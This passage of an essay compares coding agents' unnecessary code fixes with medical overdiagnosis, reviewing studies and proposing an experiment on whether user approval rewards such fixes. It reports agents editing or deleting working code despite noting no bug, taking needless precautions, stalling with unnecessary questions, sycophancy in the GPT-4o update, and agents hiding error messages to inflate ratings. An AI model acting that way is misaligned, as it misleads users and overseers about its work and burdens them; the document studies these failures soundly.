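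This is an unnecessary fix, a change to something that already worked. The system should have abstained, changing nothing and reporting that the bug was gone. The user is in much the same position as Carol, whose mammogram found a tumour that would never have harmed her.

| | Overdiagnosed patient | User with the old bug report |
|---|---|---|
| Reason to act | A test finds cancer | A report describes a bug |
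| What happens | Surgeons remove a harmless tumour | The agent edits working code |
| What the person sees | She is well | The tests pass and nothing crashes |
| What would have happened otherwise | She would have been well | The tests would have passed and nothing would have crashed |
| Possible harm | Side effects of treatment | More code to maintain, and perhaps new bugs |
| Can anyone check afterwards? | No | Usually, by restoring the old code |

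The comparison with Carol isn't exact, because she had a real tumour and there was nothing wrong with the date field. The old report is more like a false alarm that nobody followed up. A closer counterpart to overdiagnosis is a real flaw that would never have mattered, such as a function that fails on dates before 1900 in software for a shop that only takes new orders. Large programs probably contain many flaws like this, and an agent told to look for problems can find them, much as a sensitive test finds disease in the reservoir.

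Some thankful users are right, of course. Like the four groups of screened patients, they include people who really needed the help.

### How often agents fix what isn't broken

*Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler et al., 2026) introduces FixedBench, a set of 200 tasks in which the right answer is to leave the code alone. The researchers took real bug reports from open-source Python projects, applied the developers' own fix, and then gave the report to an agent as if the bug were still there. Agents could add tests or documentation, but any other change to the code counted as a failure. Across five models, agents edited working code in 35% to 65% of cases.

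The researchers examined the logs of one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, more closely. When it wrongly edited the code, it usually had not looked at the project's history or tried to reproduce the bug first. But in about a quarter of these runs, it had written that the bug was already fixed and then edited the code anyway, whereas a doctor who treats an overdiagnosed patient doesn't know that the treatment is unnecessary.

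The wording of the instructions made a large difference. The table shows how often two of the models correctly left the code alone.

| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| The bug report only | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to deal with the report | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug; if it isn't there, say so and change nothing | 80.5% | 88.5% |

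The fourth instruction worked because it treated leaving the code unchanged as a success. Sonnet noticed that the bug was gone in 80% of runs under the third instruction and 81% under the fourth, but it made unneeded edits much more often under the third. Gloaguen and colleagues suspect that the habit of making unneeded edits comes from training, where most tasks do require a change. That is plausible, but they didn't test it.

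The same instruction also made agents leave half-fixed code alone more often. In 150 cases, the researchers applied a repair that didn't work, so the agent should have changed the code. Sonnet wrongly made no change in 71% of these cases with only the bug report, and in 81% with the fourth instruction. For GPT-5.4 mini, the figures were 77% and 94%. Raising the threshold of a PSA test involves a similar trade-off, with fewer false alarms for healthy men but more missed cancers.

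The agents lost few repairs, however, because they seldom repaired half-fixed code anyway. Sonnet's success rate fell from 8.7% to 6.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. Neither model became worse at fixing bugs that nobody had worked on yet.

Newer models have the same tendency. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) tested three Claude models on pull requests, which are proposed changes that other developers review before accepting. Five of the pull requests were correct. The models had instructions to review each pull request and fix any problems it introduced, and each model tried each one five times.

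| Model | Left the code alone | Edited the code | Deleted the new feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 36% | 64% | 0% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Fable 5.1 | 0% | 80% | 20% |

Fable, the largest of the three, changed every correct pull request it was given. In a fifth of its runs, it removed the feature the pull request was meant to add, which a user would at least be likely to notice.

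Five pull requests are too few to give a reliable rate, and an instruction to fix any problems suggests that there are some. Wynter also counted every edit to the code as unnecessary, which would include a worthwhile tidy-up. In another part of the study, agents were told to fix only what a commercial checking program reported. The program reported nothing on the correct pull requests, and the agents changed nothing in any of the 75 runs. Wynter's company sells the program. Because the instructions also differed, the result doesn't show that the program itself prevents unnecessary fixes.

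Sometimes an unnecessary change does obvious damage. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, a 2026 paper, describes projects whose written instructions for agents were out of date. In 20 of 80 runs, the agent Codex CLI rewrote working code to match the old instructions. When the researchers restored the projects' original tests, the tests failed in 17 of those 20 runs. With one more sentence of instruction, the agent rewrote none of the existing code.

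### When is an edit unnecessary?

Agents also make extra changes when there is a real bug to fix. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports unintended changes to existing code in up to 59% of coding cases. But unnecessary changes are harder to identify here than in FixedBench, because some changes are needed.

In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) examined 6,728 successful repairs by 18 models. They divided each repair into blocks of changed lines, then reran the tests with one block removed at a time. They counted a block as unneeded if the tests still passed without it. By this measure, an average of 11% of the blocks in an agent's repair were unneeded, compared with 14% of those in the human developers' repairs.

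The researchers then had another AI model write small programs to examine 3,559 of the agents' unneeded blocks. The programs compared how the software behaved with each block, without it, and with the developers' repair. About 36% of the blocks made the software behave as the developers' repair did, so they were probably useful even though no test required them. About 45% changed behaviour that nobody had asked to change. Another 11% made no difference that the programs could detect, and the rest gave mixed results or matched neither version.

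Whether agents make more unneeded edits than people therefore depends on the yardstick.

| A block counts as needed if removing it... | Unneeded in agents' repairs | Unneeded in developers' repairs |
|---|---|---|
| makes a test fail | 11.3% | 13.6% |
| makes a test fail, or loses behaviour that the developers' repair has | 7.5% | 3.0% |
| makes a test fail, or changes behaviour in any way | 2.2% | 3.0% |

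Agents do slightly better than developers on the first measure, clearly worse on the second and slightly better again on the third. None of the three measures is neutral. The first leaves out everything the tests don't cover. The second uses the developers' repair as the standard, so any block in it that changes behaviour counts as needed. The third counts any change that has an effect as needed, even an unwanted one.

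Estimates of how much DCIS is overdiagnosed vary for a similar reason. The FixedBench result is less sensitive to this problem because the reported bug was already gone before the agent started. Still, an edit might have improved the code in a way the bug report didn't mention.

### Code can be restored and run again

The main difference from medicine is that someone can usually check what would have happened without the fix, whereas nobody can find out what Carol's tumour would have done if surgeons had left it in place. Developers save their work as commits, which are recorded changes that they can undo. The user with the date field can restore the version from before the agent's edit and leave the field blank. If the shop doesn't crash, the reported bug was already gone and the agent didn't fix it.

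Researchers can therefore study individual cases on a scale that isn't possible in medicine. Goel and colleagues graded about 30,000 blocks of changes one by one, while the Malmö trial could only yield an estimate of the total number of overdiagnosed women.

A rerun can mislead, however, if the tests are incomplete. Users normally have only the project's existing tests and whatever tests the agent has written. When Goel and colleagues used these to remove apparently unneeded code automatically, they removed 67% of the code that was unneeded by the second yardstick. But more than half of the blocks they removed were needed, and 11% of the repairs stopped working. Asking the agents to review their own edits broke only about 2% of repairs, but found only 36% of the unneeded code.

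A rerun also can't show what would happen later without the fix. A check for badly formatted dates may do nothing today and still prevent a crash in three years, when the shop starts importing orders from another company. Whether the check was needed depends partly on how long the software stays in use, just as overdiagnosis depends partly on how long the patient lives.

Restoring the code can't undo some of an agent's actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent's commands can delete data or expose secrets without leaving any trace in the finished code.

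### Do users check?

Many users look at the agent's work, but not always closely. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 56% of them said they inspect the changed lines, while 52% said they carefully review most or all of the code. But 69% agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with the amount of code agents produce. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, so the true review rates among developers in general may well be lower.

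*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) cites studies of public projects in which many pull requests from AI agents received no human review. *AI builds, We Analyze* (2026) examined agents' changes to the files that control how software is put together, and found that reviewers often accepted them with a simple "looks good to me".

Even a careful reviewer can miss an unnecessary fix, because the changed lines show what the agent did but not whether the bug was still there beforehand. In the example, the second check for blank dates would look sensible to someone who didn't know about the first.

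Users may notice the accumulated effect of unnecessary fixes more easily than any single case. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% had seen code become more complex, bloated or hard to maintain over time, but 83% said that agents reduced their workload. The bloat may also have other causes.

It can also be reasonable not to check. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out when checking an AI system's work saves time overall. In a simple model, it does so if the probability of a defect is greater than

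κ/(c − R)

where κ is the average time it takes to find a defect, R is the time it takes to repair one, and c is the time it costs later if nobody finds it. In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 minutes and c is 600 minutes. The threshold is 5/590, or about 0.85%, so a user should check unless the AI system is almost always right.

An unnecessary fix will often waste much less than ten hours. Suppose it adds 25 minutes of maintenance and the other figures stay the same. The threshold is then 5/15, or 33%. If one bug report in five is out of date and the agent edits the code in half of those cases, only 10% of reports lead to an unnecessary fix. On these invented figures, checking every fix would take more time than it saved. A colleague may also be the one who does the extra maintenance later, which gives the user even less reason to check.

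An agent could run the old code first and show the user whether the bug appeared. Checking whether the fix was needed would then take the user seconds instead of minutes.

### Developers who look are not grateful

Developers tend to dislike unneeded work when they do examine it. *ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models tasks in which the instructions or the project showed that a particular precaution was unnecessary, such as backing up a file that the software can easily recreate. Agents took unnecessary precautions in 11% to 59% of runs, depending on the model, and 93% of those runs still passed the tests.

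Twenty experienced developers then rated 800 successful runs without knowing which ones the researchers had classed as containing unnecessary work.

| | With unnecessary work | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Average satisfaction, out of 5 | 2.58 | 3.85 |
| Would accept the result as it is | 38% | 78% |

Most treated patients react very differently. The developers could recognise unnecessary work, but an overdiagnosed patient can't tell that an operation was unnecessary. If users always examined an agent's work this closely, agents that did more unneeded work would become less popular.

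But part of the developers' job in this study was to mark unnecessary actions. A busy user who sees only that the tests pass might be happy with the same run. None of these studies recorded how often users thank an agent for an unnecessary fix, so that part of the worked case is still a guess.

### Felt and measured benefit

Restoring the old code can show whether an edit was needed, but not whether the agent saved time. A developer who has solved a problem with AI can't solve it for the first time again without AI, so no one can observe how long that task would have taken. Nor can anyone observe how a screened patient would have fared without screening. In both cases, researchers need to compare groups.

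*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran in early 2025. The trial covered 16 developers and 246 tasks, and chance decided whether the developers could use AI on each task. They expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

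The trial can't show which tasks AI slowed down, because developers did each task only once, either with AI or without it. Lijo reanalysed the data and found that AI might have helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks.

The slowdown is probably out of date. METR (2026) reported data in February from a second experiment, which began in August 2025. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers from the first trial and 4% less for new recruits, though both confidence intervals included zero. METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit, because some developers refused to take part rather than work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without it.

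Developers may now be right that AI makes them faster, but their estimates are still a poor guide to how much. METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers' estimates in the first trial had been.

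Reviews of the wider research find a similar pattern. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026) concludes that studies of perceived productivity report more positive results than studies using objective measures. *Vibe Coding* (2026) found a gap of about 70 percentage points between the highest self-reported or company-reported gains and the lowest independent measurements. Much of that gap may reflect differences in tools, tasks and developers, so it doesn't show that people overestimate their gains by 70 points. The first METR trial is better evidence of overestimation because it compared the same developers' beliefs with their results.

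Coding activity can also rise much faster than the output of finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compared more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, with similar developers a year earlier. Using all the main types of AI coding tool raised commits by 180%, but projects by only 50% and releases by 30%. The number of new apps in the main app stores also grew, but people's total use of new apps did not.

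The contrast between 180% and 30% is slightly exaggerated. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers didn't estimate an effect on releases for agents that work independently, because those agents can't release software directly. With those agents excluded, commits rose by 140%, still far more than releases.

A rise in commits without a matching rise in releases looks rather like a rise in diagnoses without a fall in deaths. Unnecessary fixes could contribute to this gap, since they add commits but give little reason to release a new version. Demirer and colleagues instead attribute the gap to people still having to review, test and launch the software, which they can't do as quickly as AI writes code. The study didn't measure how many commits were unnecessary. But a company that judged its agents by the number of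 commits would count every unnecessary fix as extra output.

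## Whether users' thanks feed back into AI systems

One user's thanks for an unnecessary fix do little harm by themselves. For AI to have its own popularity paradox, the thanks must also lead to more unnecessary fixes. They could do so in three ways:

- Training: developers use ratings to train the next version of a model, so whatever users approve of becomes more common.
- Product decisions: a company compares versions by their ratings and by how often people come back, then releases the more popular one.
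- Recommendation: a satisfied user tells colleagues about the agent, and they start using it too.

Users' recommendations are the closest parallel to screening, where a patient's gratitude has to persuade other people before it changes anything. If a company trains an AI system on users' clicks, nobody has to be persuaded, and the approval of a few users can change how the system treats everyone.

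### How a thumbs-up becomes a reward

Many chatbots let users give each response a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Developers can turn these clicks into training like this:

1. The company stores each click along with the conversation.
2. Engineers use many such records to train a second model, called a preference model, to predict which responses people will like.
3. They give the AI system new prompts. It writes several responses to each, and the preference model scores them.
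4. A training algorithm adjusts the AI system so that it becomes more likely to write high-scoring responses. The score is the reward, and the method is a form of reinforcement learning.
5. The company releases the new version, and its users supply the next set of clicks.

Often people compare two responses instead of rating one. If the preference model gives the responses scores *a* and *b*, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

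1/(1 + e^−(a − b))

Suppose 73% of users shown the old bug report about the blank date field prefer the unnecessary edit to an honest statement that the bug is already gone. A preference model trained on these choices will score the edit about one point higher, since 1/(1 + e^−1) is 0.73. Training will then favour edits in similar cases. The score is the same whether users like the extra code or wrongly believe that the shop was broken.

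*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a test of this method on a live chatbot. The researchers trained a model to predict when users would leave a "Love" reaction, then used its predictions as a reward, with a moderate weight in one version and a heavy weight in another. Each version, and an unchanged one for comparison, answered at least a million prompts. The heavier the weight, the more Love reactions the chatbot received. But the heavily weighted version began ending conversations unnecessarily, perhaps because people tend to leave a Love reaction when they say goodbye.

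### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of user approval making a model worse is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. It made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI admits in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update also fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

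User approval influenced both the update's training and the decision to release it. OpenAI had added a training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company's release process had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on the users' approval over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

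By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong with GPT-4o. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

This shows that user approval can affect both training and releases, but not how much the thumbs data contributed. OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and recent information, and it called its explanation an early assessment. To isolate the effect of the thumbs data, it would have needed to compare the update with a version that had every change except the new reward. Its account doesn't mention such a comparison.

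The episode also differs from overdiagnosis in how quickly it ended. OpenAI reversed the update within days, partly because of user feedback. Flattery is fairly easy to recognise in a transcript, and much easier to spot than an unneeded check in working code.

### Approval of conversations that could harm the user

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the AI system made by Anthropic, where some of the researchers work. They used an AI model to look for conversations that could distort users' beliefs, value judgments or actions. For example, Claude might confirm a user's conspiracy theory, declare that the user's partner is toxic, or write a breakup message that the user sends unchanged.

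Severe cases were rare. Anthropic puts them at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions.

To see how users felt about such conversations, the researchers used a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They compared the share of thumbs-up ratings for such conversations with the average for all rated conversations.

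| What could be distorted | Thumbs-up rate when there was a moderate or severe risk | Thumbs-up rate when distortion seemed to have happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgments | Above average | Well below average |
| Actions | Above average | Well below average |

Ratings fell in cases where users tended to express regret. Some had sent a message Claude wrote, then told it they should have trusted their intuition. But people who had adopted false beliefs mostly went on believing them, and their conversations kept their high ratings. These users are the most like overdiagnosed patients, who also don't know that anything went wrong.

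The low ratings are less informative than they look, because the researchers often identified distorted actions by users' expressions of regret, and people who have just expressed regret are unlikely to click thumbs-up. The high ratings are more interesting, though people who rate conversations may differ from those who don't. The pattern held across topics, so more generous ratings for relationship advice don't fully explain it. But nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer.

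The study also tested whether a preference model would reward these responses. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit distorting responses, collected 32 responses to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used a standard preference model to select among them. Selecting more strongly for high scores did not change the share of distorting responses much.

This result weakens the case for a feedback loop. Users' raw clicks favoured risky conversations, but a preference model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness did not clearly show the same bias, though it didn't correct the problem either. The prompts were artificial and may not represent ordinary use. The main analysis also left out purely technical conversations such as coding help, so the study can't show how people rate unnecessary fixes.

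### How people rate flattering AI

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 AI models endorsed users' behaviour 49% more often than humans did. In online disputes where readers had judged the person asking to be in the wrong, the models took that person's side 51% of the time. The models were current in 2025, and newer ones may flatter less.

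The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI system that either supported or criticised them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same paper gives the results for the supported group, compared with the criticised group:

| What participants reported | Difference in the supported group |
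|---|---|
| How right they had been in the conflict | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 10% lower |
| Quality of the AI's responses | 9% higher |
| Likelihood of using the AI again for similar questions | 13% higher |

Participants liked the response that made them less willing to apologise, and many didn't recognise it as flattery. They described the flattering system as objective or fair about as often as the critical one.

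However, the critical system was instructed to treat the user's behaviour as unjustified and morally unacceptable, so some of the difference in ratings may come from users' dislike of being condemned rather than their enjoyment of flattery. Users may not mind an agent telling them that a bug is already gone, because that doesn't condemn anyone.

The experiment also measured only what people said, after one conversation, that they would do, not whether they came back. Participants weren't asked whether they would recommend the system, and none of these studies tested recommendation, though it is an obvious way for approval to spread.

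### What happens when raters see only part of the work

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) is a theoretical analysis of what happens when people rate work they can't fully see. For example, a person might see an agent's log but not everything it did. The person rates the work by how good they estimate it was, so training rewards work that looks good to the rater.

One of the two failures they describe is deceptive inflation, in which the system gets better ratings by making people overestimate its work. For instance, an agent fails to install some software but hides the error messages, and the user takes the clean log as a sign that the installation went well.

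In overjustification, a system gets people to underestimate its work less, but does worse work. For example, when an agent installs a package successfully, the log normally shows nothing, so a suspicious user may think the agent skipped the job. Training can then teach the agent to produce a long log that the user would rather not read. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work in detail, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

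They prove that at least one of these problems must occur if the system with the best ratings isn't the best system, and the best system doesn't get the best ratings. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater. The reasoning can be put like this:

1. The average estimate minus the average true value equals the average overestimation minus the average underestimation.
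2. The top-rated system has a higher estimate than the best system but a lower true value, so this difference must be larger for it.
3. The difference can be larger only if people overestimate the top-rated system more or underestimate it less.

The same reasoning could apply to unnecessary fixes, though Lang and colleagues didn't study them. The table gives invented values out of ten for two responses to the old bug report.

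| Agent's response | True value | Value as the user sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Says the bug is gone and changes nothing | 10 | 6 |
| Adds a second check for blank dates | 8 | 9 |

The user gives the honest answer only 6 because she is only 60% sure that the agent really looked. The extra maintenance takes two points off the edit's value, but she notices only one. Training on her ratings would favour the edit. This would be both deceptive inflation, because she overestimates the edit by a point, and overjustification, because the agent does worse work to avoid her suspicion.

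If the agent also showed her the old code running without a crash, the 6 might rise to nearly 10, and the honest answer would win. An agent can therefore display effort usefully by showing that it checked.

The theorem covers an ideal case with unlimited ratings, so it can't show how often real agents behave this way. The problem would also disappear if raters knew exactly how the system behaves and reasoned perfectly about it. Lang and colleagues' experiments used small simulated examples.

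### Rating after the consequences are known

One possible remedy is to ask for ratings later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested this with advice chatbots, including one that helps people choose products. A shopper might want a television with 8K resolution when none on offer has it. If the chatbot falsely says that one does, the shopper will rate it well before the television arrives, but not afterwards.

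The researchers trained one version of the chatbot on ratings given straight after the conversation, and another on ratings given after the rater had seen a simulated outcome, such as whether the product met the shopper's needs. AI models gave the ratings during training. The simulation didn't depend on what the chatbot had told the shopper, so the chatbot couldn't improve the outcome by exaggerating.

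They then tested both versions with 200 people, who gave one rating after the conversation and a second after buyers learned whether the product met their requirements.

| Result in the human study | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost the same, so a company that looked only at those would have had no reason to prefer the more honest chatbot.

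But waiting wouldn't necessarily help with an unnecessary fix. The buyer eventually discovers that the television isn't 8K, but a month after the agent's edit, the online shop still hasn't crashed, which seems to confirm that the edit worked. Similarly, an overdiagnosed patient who is well after ten years may become more certain that screening saved her.

In both cases, the person needs to know what would have happened without the intervention. Liang and colleagues' study has a small version of this problem, because people who bought nothing received no further information. Someone the chatbot had talked out of a good purchase could therefore remain satisfied.

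### Agents may learn the habit without any thanks

The main argument against an AI popularity paradox is that coding agents could make unnecessary fixes even if no user had ever thanked them. Developers train these agents largely on tasks that a computer can grade by running tests. For example, Cursor, which makes a coding tool, created some training tasks for its Composer 2.5 agent from real projects with large sets of tests.

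Gloaguen and colleagues suspect the habit arises because most of these tasks require a change. If 1,000 tasks all contain a real bug, an agent that changes nothing fails every one, while an agent that always edits passes some. Training on those tasks would teach the agent to edit without any feedback from users.

Adding some tasks where the bug is already fixed might not be enough to break the habit, because the tests pass whether the agent changes nothing or adds a harmless extra check. Developers would also have to penalise unnecessary edits.

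Gloaguen and colleagues also found that more reasoning made little difference. GPT-5.4 mini correctly left the code alone 61.5% of the time at the lowest reasoning setting and 65.8% at the highest, a difference that could be due to chance. Telling it that it could leave the code unchanged had a much larger effect. This fits their explanation, but it would also fit an agent that had learned from users' approval that people who report bugs want to see a fix. Gloaguen and colleagues call making unnecessary changes "task-level sycophancy", because the agent accepts the report's assumption that there is a bug.

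Companies can also resist the pressure to please users. According to Anthropic, sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next. If so, user approval doesn't inevitably make models more sycophantic.

Coding agents can be trained on users' behaviour as well as on tests. In March 2026, Cursor described training Composer this way, releasing a new version as often as every five hours. According to Daily Dose of DS, a site that teaches data science, the reward can depend, for example, on whether the user keeps an edit and whether they send a dissatisfied message afterwards. Cursor reports that after such training, agents' edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied messages fell by 3.13%.

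User approval can therefore affect a coding agent even if nobody clicks a thumbs-up. An unnecessary fix that users don't notice stays in the code and may count as a success. Cursor's figures don't show how many of the edits that users kept were necessary.

Rewarding an agent based on users' reactions could also make it do too little. daily.dev, a news site for developers, reports that in the same training, Composer learned to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions, apparently to avoid a bad score.

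### Which links have evidence

| Link in a possible AI popularity paradox | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Agents change code that already works | Shown in tests |
| Users don't notice that the change was unnecessary | Likely in many cases, since reviews are often quick |
| Users prefer an unnecessary fix to hearing that nothing needs fixing | Inferred from studies of flattery and advice |
| Approval influences training and product decisions | Shown for chatbots, and for training in at least one coding agent |
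| Satisfied users recommend the agent to others | Plausible, but not measured in these studies |
| The feedback leads to more unnecessary fixes | Not shown |

The weakest part of the case is the claim that users prefer unnecessary fixes, because none of these studies measures that preference in ordinary use. The closest is *ParanoiaEval*, in which developers disliked unnecessary precautions but had been asked to look for them.

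Users' approval of flattery is only indirect evidence, because being told you were right is pleasant in itself, whereas an extra check for blank dates pleases you only if you think it solved a problem. Some users might be just as happy to hear that their software already works, especially if the answer comes quickly and with proof.

### An experiment to test the loop

A company could test the missing link with real bug reports that developers have confirmed are out of date. It would randomly assign each user to one of three groups.

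| Group | What the agent does | What the user learns |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fix | Makes an unnecessary edit | The tests pass |
| Fix with explanation | Makes the same edit | The tests pass, but the old code worked too |
| No fix | Changes nothing | The bug is gone, and here is the old code running without it |

Researchers would compare the groups' ratings, how often people used the agent over the next month, and whether they recommended it. If the ordinary fix got better ratings than the fix with an explanation, some of the approval would depend on users not knowing that the edit was unnecessary. If it also got better ratings than no fix, training on those ratings would reward unnecessary edits.

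An explanation might lower ratings simply because it gives people more to read. The researchers could check this by giving some users with real bugs a similar note saying that the old code did fail.

To reliably detect a difference between 80% and 75% approval, the experiment would need about 1,100 ratings in each group. If only one user in 100 left a rating unprompted, that would require 110,000 users per group, so it would be better to ask every user for a rating. Afterwards, the company should tell users about any unnecessary edits and offer to restore the old code.

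These results would show what users reward, but not whether the rewards change the agent. To test that, developers could train three copies of the same agent on the same tasks. The first would learn only from automatic tests. The second would also learn from ratings by users who saw only the agent's work, and the third would also learn from ratings by users who saw the work and knew whether a fix had been needed.

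Researchers would then give all three copies a new set of bug reports, including some where the bug was gone and some where an earlier repair had failed. The failed repairs would expose an agent that avoided unnecessary edits by never editing anything. If the second copy edited working code more often than the other two, that would be strong evidence that uninformed approval makes the problem worse. Repeating the process with ratings from the new agents' users would show whether the effect grows.

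If all three copies made unnecessary edits equally often, users' thanks would probably not be the cause. Developers would then do better to change the training tasks than how they collect ratings.
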